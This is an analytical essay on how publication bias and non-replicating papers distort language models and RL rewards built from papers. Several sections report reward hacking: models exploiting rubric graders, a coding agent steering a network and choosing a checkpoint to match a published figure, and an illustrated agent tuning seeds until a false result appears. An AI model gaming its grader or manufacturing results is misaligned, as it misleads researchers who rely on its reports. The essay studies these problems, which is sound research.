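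In an analysis of abstracts from about 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine, where AI use is higher. If AI caused the rise, future models will train on an even more selective literature. The timing is suggestive, but a chatbot that edits an abstract might remove a null claim that is still in the paper.

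### Experiments on simulated participants

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with language models in place of people. In each experiment, participants read an invented scenario and answered questions about it. The researchers adapted the materials for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, adding explanations where the models needed them, and compared the results with those from the original human participants.

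The models reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects, in which changing one feature of the scenario alters the responses. They reproduced 46 to 63% of interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Their effects were about two to three times as large as those in the human studies. When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant effect 68 to 83% of the time. They did worse on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

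Those results resemble what a model would learn from a selective literature. The models reproduced published main effects more often than new human participants did in SCORE, although the two projects used different studies. The models also seemed to find effects almost everywhere.

But learning from inflated papers doesn't easily explain effects two to three times as large as the published ones. A model that had learned the published effect sizes perfectly would reproduce them at their published size, so something else must have made the effects larger.

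### Too little variety or a learned bias?

Li Ning, one of the researchers, suggests in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that differences between groups may look larger because the models' responses vary less within each group. People are distractible and differ from one another, whereas repeated calls to one model essentially question the same participant again. The team set constraints to make the models simulate diverse populations, but these may not have added enough variety.

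If a model's responses vary less than people's do, it can overstate a standardised effect size even when it gets the group averages right. A standardised effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. Suppose the averages of two groups of people differ by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so the effect size is 0.4. If a model reproduces the 0.5-point difference but its responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect size is 1.0, which is two and a half times too large.

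Low variety can also create significant results. With 100 participants in each group, a difference of 0.15 points is far from significant with the human standard deviation (p = 0.40) but significant with the model's (p = 0.03).

The rates in Cui and colleagues' summary fit both explanations, but other measurements could separate them.

| Measurement | If responses vary too little | If the model has learned a bias towards positive findings |
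|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups in scale points | Close to the human difference | Larger than the human difference |
| Significant results where humans showed none | In either direction | Mostly in the direction the researchers predicted |
| Effects after adding realistic variety | Close to human size | Still too large |
| Experiments designed after the model's training | As inflated as for older experiments | Less inflated, if the model was recalling particular findings |

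In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier tried to make simulated participants more varied by giving each one a persona with its own demographic and psychological traits. In their pilot, which used studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology, the average variance of responses rose 2.4-fold. If the differences between groups stayed the same, this would reduce standardised effects by about a third. That would not remove a two- to threefold inflation, which needs four to nine times the variance, but the pilot used different studies and models.

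With personas, the simulated results agreed with the Many Labs 2 replications in 37.5% of studies, compared with 7.7% without them. Even with personas, agreement was only 14.3% for findings that had failed to replicate, which might mean that the models were repeating the original papers. But without personas, they agreed with only 16.7% of the successful replications, so they were not simply reproducing published results. The percentages match counts as small as 6 of 16 studies, 1 of 7 and 1 of 6, so this is weak evidence either way.

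Rewording an experiment can show more directly whether a model is recalling it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning. Human and model responses then diverged noticeably, even for CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on psychological responses. A model that relies on familiar wording would behave this way, but so would one that misread the new question.

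New experiments would give the best test. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, points out that published experiments are probably in the training data, so a model that reproduces their results may only have memorized them.

### Retractions

A model could correct some of its mistaken beliefs by remembering which papers journals have retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models, without web access, on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. All the articles had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models were given each title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted.

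GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Combining them would hardly have helped, because all three missed the same 125 articles. When a model did recognise a retraction, its explanation was often wrong. In some wrong answers, the model wrote only that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests it had relied on the text in the prompt instead of what it had learned in training.

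On a comparison set of articles that had not been retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers based on the title and abstract. It is therefore worth checking any article they report as retracted, but there is very little reason to trust an article just because they don't.

Asking a model to look for errors did not reliably distinguish bad papers from good ones. In a follow-up test on the comparison set, all three models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they assessed, and Gemma 3 did so in at least 97% of the articles from every journal.

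Frontier models with web access may do much better. But a model may not use the information it has access to. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. A developer can avoid relying on the model to notice retractions by checking each paper against a retraction database before the agent reads it. This check will miss most papers that failed to replicate, because they are never retracted.

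### Summaries

An agent's notes on a paper can also leave out the limits that made the original claim defensible. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped quantities so that results seemed to apply to everyone, changed the past tense to the present, or turned results into advice.

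For example, a summary of the statin study could replace the percentages for its 203 patients with "statins reduce atrial fibrillation", which is correct according to the PubMedQA answer key.

When summarizing research, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so in 20% at most. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with expert summaries of the same medical articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds about 1.9-fold. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should repeat the test on the model in use.

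Broad summaries make a model overestimate how widely a result applies. A model can overgeneralise a null result as easily as a positive one, so these summaries don't necessarily favour positive findings.

### How confident are models?

Lee argues that models trained on papers that mostly report positive results will overestimate how often experiments succeed. Lee has proposed but not run a test that would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for each trial's chance of success, and compare the answers with the outcomes.

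A related test in biology found the opposite. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 questions from real data for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, such as whether a drug reduces a gene's activity in a particular type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 related results and gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. The data supported exactly half of the hypotheses, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave probabilities that were too low on average.

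Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, both models would rank the supported one higher about 74 to 75% of the time. But their Brier scores, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, were no better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Telling them that half of the hypotheses were true improved their probabilities somewhat but made their rankings worse.

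A low starting probability may be sensible outside this benchmark, if most drugs don't affect most genes. But the result shows that training on a mostly positive literature doesn't automatically make a model too confident about every hypothesis.

The models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing how far a result moved a model's odds with how far it should have moved them, given the outcomes. For illustration, a model whose updates were twice as large as they should be on a logarithmic scale would multiply its odds by ten after reading a paper that justified multiplying them by only about three. An agent like this could start out sceptical and still become too confident after reading a few favourable papers, so it matters more which papers it retrieves.

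### The null result gap

Chauhan tries to express the literature's bias as a single number, the null result gap. It is the share of hypotheses in the literature that appear as positive findings, minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92% and takes the second, 36%, from an earlier project that replicated 100 studies, which gives a gap of 0.56. Chauhan estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three estimates as rough.

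The figure for drug discovery draws partly on Begley and Ellis, who Chauhan says reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies. Begley and Ellis reported six, or 11%, so Chauhan seems to have mistaken the percentage for the count. Correcting the error lowers the success rate from 21% to 11%, which would widen the gap. But Amgen deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, so neither figure represents drug research as a whole.

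SCORE allows a better estimate for the social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 89.6% of claims were significant and that the replication rate by claim was 55.1%, a gap of 0.34. However, the 89.6% comes from a sample that included null claims, while the replications covered only positive ones. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore assumes that 55.1% of null claims conceal a real effect.

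Counting the null claims separately avoids this. Let p be the share of claims that are positive, r the share of positive claims that are true, and q the share of null claims that missed a real effect. Then:

gap = p(1 − r) − (1 − p)q

The first term counts false positive claims, and the second subtracts the real effects that researchers reported as null. The table uses p = 0.896. The 43% and 75% rows come from the range of PPVs estimated earlier for this literature.

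| Share of positive claims that are true (r) | Gap if every null claim is correct | Gap if half of null claims missed a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (lowest PPV estimate) | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 49.3% (replication rate by paper) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 55.1% (replication rate by claim) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 75% (highest PPV estimate) | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The gap is positive in every row, so Chauhan is right that this literature looks more successful than it is. But the size of the gap depends mainly on r, which replications don't measure directly. Every value in the table is below Chauhan's 0.56 for psychology. The gap also doesn't measure inflated effect sizes, since a true effect reported at twice its size counts as correct.

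### The amplification index

Chauhan then argues that an agent makes the gap worse at three stages: when it retrieves papers, when it writes about them, and when an automated judge scores the result. The amplification index multiplies a factor for each stage:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Multiplying this by the psychology gap of 0.56 gives 1.22, which Chauhan takes to mean that the system has little pressure left to represent failed hypotheses. Using the gap of 0.40 from SCORE instead gives 0.87. Neither number is a probability, and it isn't clear what a developer would observe if one of them were correct.

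Chauhan acknowledges that the factors are assumptions, and the evidence behind them measures other things. The retrieval factor of 1.4 rests partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. The gap already includes this publication bias, so the index risks counting it twice. The writing factor comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's work, which measured broad conclusions rather than positive ones. The judging factor comes from studies in which judges preferred longer answers or the answer shown first.

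Chauhan also shows that smaller factors still produce amplification. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the index cannot show an agent correcting the literature. An agent that searched specifically for failed replications might have a retrieval factor below 1.

The size of the amplification depends on whether the factors multiply the share of claims that are positive or the odds that a claim is positive. If 89.6% of claims are already positive, the share can grow by a factor of only 1.12 before it reaches 100%. If the factors multiply the odds, an index of 2.18 raises the share from about 90% to 95%.

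Chauhan suggests that a developer could measure the factors directly by building a collection of papers with a known proportion of null results and testing retrieval and writing on matched hypotheses. If half of the papers in the collection were positive but 70% of those retrieved were, the developer would have a measured value for the retrieval factor. Until someone does this, the index can help identify where to look for bias but not estimate how much there is.

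### Marking reliable sources

If a model could learn which sources to trust, a selective literature would do less damage. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens in ordinary training. The researchers gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on statements about who each name referred to. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and statements with the other never did.

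The researchers then trained the model on new statements, without any questions to show which were right. The model relied more on the new statements that carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. It shrank when the strings predicted reliability less consistently, which would be true of any label on real papers.

A developer might use this by marking papers in the training text as replicated, failed or untested. But in the experiment, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text. If most of the text repeats a false finding, a failed replication will contradict that text, and the model could learn to rely less on replications. The marks would probably help only if the training also included questions whose answers came from independent tests.

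### Could a model know better than the papers?

A recent model's training data includes replications, criticism and arguments about whole fields as well as the original papers, and a famous failure can generate a large literature of its own. A model might therefore treat ego depletion as doubtful even though most of the papers about it are positive. Some evidence suggests that models have learned a lot about experiments. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a *Nature* study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well.

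*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) proposes using simulated participants to indicate which findings will replicate, but Cui and colleagues' results suggest caution. Suppose a model shows an effect in 77% of cases where it is real and 75% of cases where it isn't, roughly the middle of their two ranges. A positive simulation would then raise the probability of a real effect from 50% to only 51%. If half of the false effects ran opposite to the claim, and so counted against it, the probability would rise to 67%. The method's value therefore depends on how often false effects run in the claimed direction.

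A model may also learn that a finding failed to replicate and still give advice that relies on it. It could answer correctly when asked whether ego depletion has replicated, then recommend an intervention based on ego depletion when asked how to improve self-control. Developers can test for this by asking both kinds of question about the same finding.

Debates can only help a model judge findings that someone has debated. The SCORE researchers sampled 3,900 papers and completed replications of 164, about 4%. Other researchers will have tried to replicate some of the rest, but many published labels have no debate that the model could have read. To doubt those findings, the model would have to recognise the features that unreliable papers share.

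## Using published findings as the reward

If a model has read enough criticism of a finding to doubt it, reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the paper can train that doubt away. Developers turn papers into scores in several ways, and a wrong paper does different damage in each case. They may ask the model for the paper's stated answer, ask it which of two published ideas performed better, grade its research plan against criteria drawn from the paper, or have it rerun an experiment and compare its figures with the paper's.

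### Matching a stated answer

In *PaperSearchQA* (2026), researchers from Stanford University, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub Network and KTH trained agents to answer questions by searching 16 million biomedical abstracts. GPT-4.1 read one abstract at a time and wrote three questions about it, each with a short answer such as the name of a gene or drug. This produced 54,907 training questions, and the model calls cost about $600 in total. The verifier accepted only exact matches to the answer or a listed synonym. The researchers ruled out yes/no questions because agents that reasoned badly would too often be rewarded for a lucky guess.

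Many of the answers are textbook facts, such as the gene behind sickle cell anaemia, so the failure rates from SCORE or the cancer project would overstate the share of wrong labels. Other answers are more likely to be wrong. The answer key for one sample question lists duloxetine as the most effective drug for nerve damage from the chemotherapy drug oxaliplatin. A single abstract can seldom settle which drug is best, so later trials could contradict this answer, as they did the statin answer.

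Training raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on held-out questions to 51.0%, compared with 36.5% for the same model with ordinary retrieval. But the held-out questions came from the same process as the training questions and probably contain the same kinds of error, so an agent that trusts whichever abstract it finds would look accurate on them too.

The agents' behaviour also became less varied. Late in training they mostly picked out keywords, searched, and answered with very little reasoning about the documents. The researchers suspect the questions were too similar to require anything else. A reward based on one abstract also gives an agent no reason to compare several.

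The researchers acknowledge that another abstract might support a different answer, although their expert reviewers found such cases rare. They suggest that later projects could retrieve all the relevant papers and check them for conflicts before using a question. As with the fly immunity claims, this would catch contradicted findings but not untested ones.

### Predicting which idea worked better

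An agent that proposes hundreds of ideas needs some way to choose which ones to test. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to make that choice. They took results from Papers with Code, a now-closed site that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. Each of their 11,488 examples contains a research goal, two ideas described without names, dates or results, and a label showing which idea scored higher. The training examples all come from natural language processing.

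A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea whichever one it saw first, so random guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, scored 20.1% before training, or 25.3% when it reasoned before answering. Supervised training on the labels raised its score to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to explain its choices. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, and formatting could add or subtract up to one point. Their main version reached 71.35% accuracy. Because the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanation, one version stopped reasoning altogether, and another drifted towards superficial reasons, such as one idea being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

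A label in this dataset can be wrong even if all results are reported honestly. Some scores come from papers that did not introduce the method being scored, and their authors may have tuned it less carefully than their own. An error in a score makes the label wrong only if it changes which idea wins. For illustration, suppose the random error in each score is half the standard deviation of scores on that leaderboard. Two ideas whose true scores are one standard deviation apart would then appear in the wrong order about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for ideas two standard deviations apart. The pairs with the closest scores, about one standard deviation apart, make up 58% of all pairs.

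Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but errors that keep favouring the same kind of idea do not. Researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it beats the old ones, so newer methods may have an unfair advantage. On the easiest pairs, all but one of the trained models leaned strongly towards newer ideas. Mule and colleagues plausibly suggest that newer ideas are often better, but selective publication would produce the same pattern.

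Leaderboards also leave out failed ideas that were never published. A model that is good at ranking published methods may be much worse at ranking an agent's own proposals, many of which won't work at all. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project of this kind, also tested its system on unpublished projects, which avoids this selection in the test data but not in the training data.

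The skill may not transfer well between fields either. On pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the supervised model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. This test also included pairs with nearly equal scores, so the change of field explains only part of the drop. A developer can avoid published scores by using records of real experiments, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*.

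### Satisfying a rubric drawn from a paper

Developers can also take the criteria for a rubric judge from a paper, since it describes a research plan that its authors thought worth carrying out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each paper. The papers covered machine learning, medicine and eight quantitative subjects, including physics and economics. The agent saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the agent, made before training, then checked the plan against the criteria. The reward was the share of criteria the plan met, minus a penalty if the plan was too long.

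Machine learning specialists preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, and judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan. But they judged by reading, and nobody carried out the plans. A criterion based on a false finding can look necessary to an expert, since the finding presumably convinced the paper's reviewers too.

Suppose a paper reports that a new component makes a model train faster, when the real cause was a better learning rate. If two of the ten criteria require the component, a plan that tests the learning rate first and leaves the component out can score at most 0.8, even though it is the better plan. It would score 0 if it were graded against an answer key instead.

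Some of what the model learned doesn't seem to depend on particular findings. After training on medical papers, it improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from the quantitative subjects, where it did better than the model trained on those subjects. Good planning habits, such as checking for confounders, would explain this. The grader also enforced seven general guidelines that don't come from any one paper, including one that a plan should have no overlooked flaws.

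Goel and colleagues found that the model could exploit its grader. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers used the version from step 100. A stronger grader can reveal this kind of problem, but it can't reveal that a paper is wrong if it grades by the same criteria. Even a panel of three leading models agreed only modestly with the human experts (Cohen's kappa 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

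In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed one source of error by leaving numerical results out of the material used to write the criteria. They processed 20,000 papers, about half in computer science and a quarter each in physics and economics. To keep a model from scoring well by paraphrasing the question, they drew the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its method and experimental design. Only 3.7% of the criteria could be inferred from the question alone, compared with 11.9 to 34.1% in existing datasets.

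When a rubric leaves out the results, a plan can score well without predicting a false finding, but it may still have to copy the method that produced the finding. For example, a rubric from a candidate-gene study of depression might require a plan to test the serotonin transporter variant. A plan for a genome-wide study, which is the better design, would miss that criterion.

A rubric can also do harm through what it leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader that applied the criteria accurately. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same group of leading models who worked without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. A rubric drawn from one paper is unlikely to reward an agent for raising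 the possibility that the paper's main result is wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that rubrics below a certain quality are worse than none.

Giving refusals a reward of zero in training would also teach an agent to answer even when it lacked evidence. In one of the benchmarks that Wang, Lu and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes declined to answer because it judged the information it had retrieved insufficient. Each refusal scored zero, which pulled its average below those of the other general-purpose models.

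### Reproducing a figure: Faraday and Replica

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, went further and had the agent run experiments. Their task set, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has to reproduce that figure. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

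The agent has an hour, internet access and a seventh of an H200, a high-end graphics processor. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can. The researchers trained an agent called Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work and instructs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

For every task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. Codex then acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's code and the record of its work, compare its figure with the original, and rerun the code if necessary. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, and the reward is their average:

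- how closely the figure resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing budget
- whether the agent acted with scientific integrity

In the last stages of training, each run's reward was the average of three separate judgements. By this measure, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks.

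To see whether the judge's scores matched human opinion, Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had or were working towards PhDs to rank six attempts at the same figure. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
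|---|---|---|
| Two judgements by the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and humans | 0.19 | about 60% |

The ten tasks in this comparison were the ones on which the rubric judge disagreed most with a simpler judge, so agreement with humans may be higher on typical tasks. The humans also disagreed a good deal among themselves. Still, the judge's repeated judgements agree with each other much more than they agree with the humans'. Averaging three judgements reduces random variation, but if the judge favours figures that look like the published one, all three will share that bias.

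### An honest run and a tuned run

Of the five dimensions, one rewards resemblance to the original figure and another rewards support for the paper's claim. Both could lower an honest agent's score when the paper is wrong. The following illustration is not based on measurements.

Suppose a published finding is false and the judge reads the rubric literally. An agent that runs the right experiment and reports that the effect did not appear scores 0 on those two dimensions, so it can get at most 0.6 overall, with full marks on the other three. Another agent tries different random seeds, settings and stopping points until the published pattern appears, then reports only that version. If the judge doesn't notice, this agent scores 1.0. If the judge notices and gives it 0 for integrity and for testing what the paper describes, it still scores 0.6, which is the most the honest agent can get.

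| Run | Resemblance | Claim | Other three dimensions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, rubric read literally | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Tuned, not caught | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Tuned, caught | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Honest, with credit for a negative result | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 |

One tuned run that goes undetected is enough to push training in the wrong direction. Faraday's training compares each run's score with the average of the other seven attempts at the same task. If seven honest runs score 0.6 and a tuned run scores 1.0, the tuned run is 0.40 above the average of the others, and each honest run is about 0.06 below.

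The final row of the table shows how much credit for an honest negative result would help. If the judge catches tuning with probability d, a tuned run scores 1 − 0.4d on average, so an honest run that scores 0.9 does better once d exceeds 25%. Harsher penalties would also help. If a caught run scored 0 overall, an honest run would do better at detection rates above 40%, even without credit for negative results.

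The actual rubrics are more lenient than the literal reading. Falck and colleagues print three, chosen at random, and all three give some credit for admitting that a result did not appear. One is for a paper claiming that extra "peephole" connections help a type of neural network learn precise timing. An agent scores 0 on the claim if the ordinary network does just as well and the agent fails to acknowledge that this contradicts the paper. It can get full marks if its results differ because the experiment was scaled down, as long as it still shows the comparison and states the caveat. Another rubric gives full marks to an agent that reproduces most of a claim and flags the part that failed. The third allows some deviation, but only if the expected shape still dominates.

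None of the three sets a score for a sound experiment that contradicts the paper because the paper is wrong. The peephole rubric comes closest, but it assumes that the contradiction comes from the agent's smaller scale. An agent could learn from this to blame its own experiment for every negative result, which would also protect false findings.

Two of the rubrics base full marks for resemblance mainly on having the right panels, axes and labels. An honest negative result could do well on that dimension, so 0.9 is a realistic score under some rubrics.

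There is also indirect evidence that the judge penalizes tuning. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly rewrote the instructions for Codex after reading earlier attempts and the judge's feedback. In the final version, Claude warned against choosing seeds or stopping points to get the expected direction, and added, "An honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match." This is Claude's summary of the feedback, and it can only reflect tuning that the judge caught. The instructions given to every agent leave some room for tuning, because they allow an agent to use the rest of the paper to check and improve its figure, as long as the figure comes from real experiments.

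### Did training make Faraday more rigorous?

Falck and colleagues compared runs by hand and found several in which Faraday did better science than the other agents. In the timing experiment, networks at first failed to learn. Codex began to construct one by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train one properly. The rival agent, Codex working alone, steered its network towards the desired behaviour and picked a saved version that showed the published result. The judge gave Faraday the higher score, so the judge doesn't always reward tuning. In a materials-science task, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread, while its rival ran each once.

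The researchers chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead over Claude was largest. On average, Faraday's advantage came from more thorough experiments, better reproduction of the claims and figures that looked more like the originals. The two were about equal on integrity and on following the paper's method. Human experts put Faraday's attempt first in 71% of 41 rankings, but that study included only attempts to which the judge had already given a clear lead.

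This evidence is also limited because Replica uses well-regarded papers, most of whose results are presumably right. A more careful experiment will therefore tend to produce the published figure, so rigour and agreement with that figure earn the same reward. The evidence doesn't show whether Faraday would stay rigorous when the two conflict.

Another of the researchers' experiments comes close to testing this. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten papers, including the hidden figure, in two ways. One version kept the claim but changed the dataset, and the other changed the claim, usually to its opposite. For instance, a paper showing that a correction step in the Adam training method prevents instability became one showing that the step is unnecessary. The judge preferred Faraday's attempts to Codex's on 19 of the 20 tasks.

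Falck and colleagues present this as weak evidence that Faraday can innovate, and caution that they never validated the judge on such tasks. But if the original claims were true, many of the reversed ones should be false, and an honest agent should fail to reproduce them. Faraday's higher scores could mean that it ran better experiments and reported the contradiction, or that it was better at producing whatever the altered paper claimed. Reading the runs on the reversed claims would show which explanation is right.

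The researchers estimate that three major machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, and accept that some would involve results that don't replicate. They think their choice of well-regarded papers has largely protected them from this so far. If even 5% of the 36,000 tasks were based on false results, 1,800 tasks a year would reward agents for reproducing them. The researchers conclude that training at that scale would need judges that can recognise such results and agents that test and report them honestly.

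Giving full credit for every negative result would not solve this, because an agent could run a weak experiment every time and honestly report that it failed. Faraday failed to reproduce several findings the researchers were confident in, and an hour on part of a processor is often too little to detect a real effect. A safer rule would give credit for a negative result only if the agent also shows that its experiment could have detected the effect, for example by finding a known effect of similar size with the same setup.

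### What a wrong paper does to each reward

A wrong finding does more damage when more of the score depends on agreeing with it. The score depends entirely on agreement under an answer key, but may hardly depend on it under a rubric based on methods. When a finding has a substantial chance of being wrong, developers should therefore prefer to reward sound methods over the published conclusion, and check that the methods they reward are worth copying.

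| System | Source of truth | Fields | Effect of a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PaperSearchQA* | Short answer from one abstract | Biology and medicine | The error scores 1 and the correct answer scores 0 |
| Mule and colleagues | Higher score on a benchmark | Natural language processing, with tests in other fields | The label is wrong only if the error changes the winner |
| Goel and colleagues | Ten criteria from a paper, plus general guidelines | Machine learning, medicine and eight quantitative subjects | A sound plan loses the criteria that rely on the false finding |
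| *PaperGym* | Ten criteria from a paper's method and experimental design, plus general criteria | Computer science, physics and economics | A false result has little direct effect, but a poor method can become a requirement |
| Falck and colleagues | Original figure, paper's claim and the judge's review of the work | Machine learning, with tests in other sciences | An honest run can lose up to two of five dimensions unless the rubric credits negative results |

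## Calculating what wrong labels do to reinforcement learning

The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are and on whether the errors follow a pattern the agent can learn. Youden's index, J, measures how often a verifier errs. A false positive occurs when the verifier rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative when it gives a correct answer no reward. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that earn reward, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that don't. Then:

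J = 1 − FNR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the verifier rewards correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and when J is below 0, it rewards wrong answers at a higher rate. Mistakes in the answer key count as verifier errors here.

### Why the learning signal scales with J

An answer's advantage, as before, is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation (σ). If scores are 0 or 1, correct answers average 1 − FNR and wrong answers average FPR. The difference between these is J. Subtracting the same group average from both leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by σ gives:

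average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ

Suppose an agent is right half the time, and the verifier has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%. Then J is 0.7, σ is about 0.5, and the gap in advantage is 1.4. With a perfect verifier the gap would be 2, so the errors weaken the signal by about 30%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to work out how accuracy changes during training. Let w be the share of the agent's answers to a question that are wrong, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the simplest case:

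rate of change of w = −η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If it is exactly zero, accuracy drifts without improving. If it is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate, and more training makes the agent worse.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random to produce different values of J. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

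| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. The collapse at −0.1 looks too severe for such a weak signal, and Rad and colleagues think part of it may come from answers that scored zero because they ran past the length limit. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula partly explains this. Most of the model's answers were wrong, so when the only errors were false negatives, very few answers earned reward, which made σ smaller and the signal stronger.

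### Random errors mostly slow learning

According to the equation, any J above zero leads to the same final accuracy, and a lower J only delays it. At a J of 0.5, training would take about twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to confirm this prediction, and a later test found evidence against it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two smaller models on school maths problems and increased the number of answers sampled per question. Models trained with noisy rewards remained less accurate than those trained with clean rewards, despite the extra computing.

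The prediction also changes if the developer adds a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model close to its starting point. Accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training can't make up for a poor verifier.

Even so, some models tolerate a lot of random error. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of them, so that wrong answers earned reward and correct ones earned nothing. This makes J 0.2 overall. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of the problems, where J is zero.

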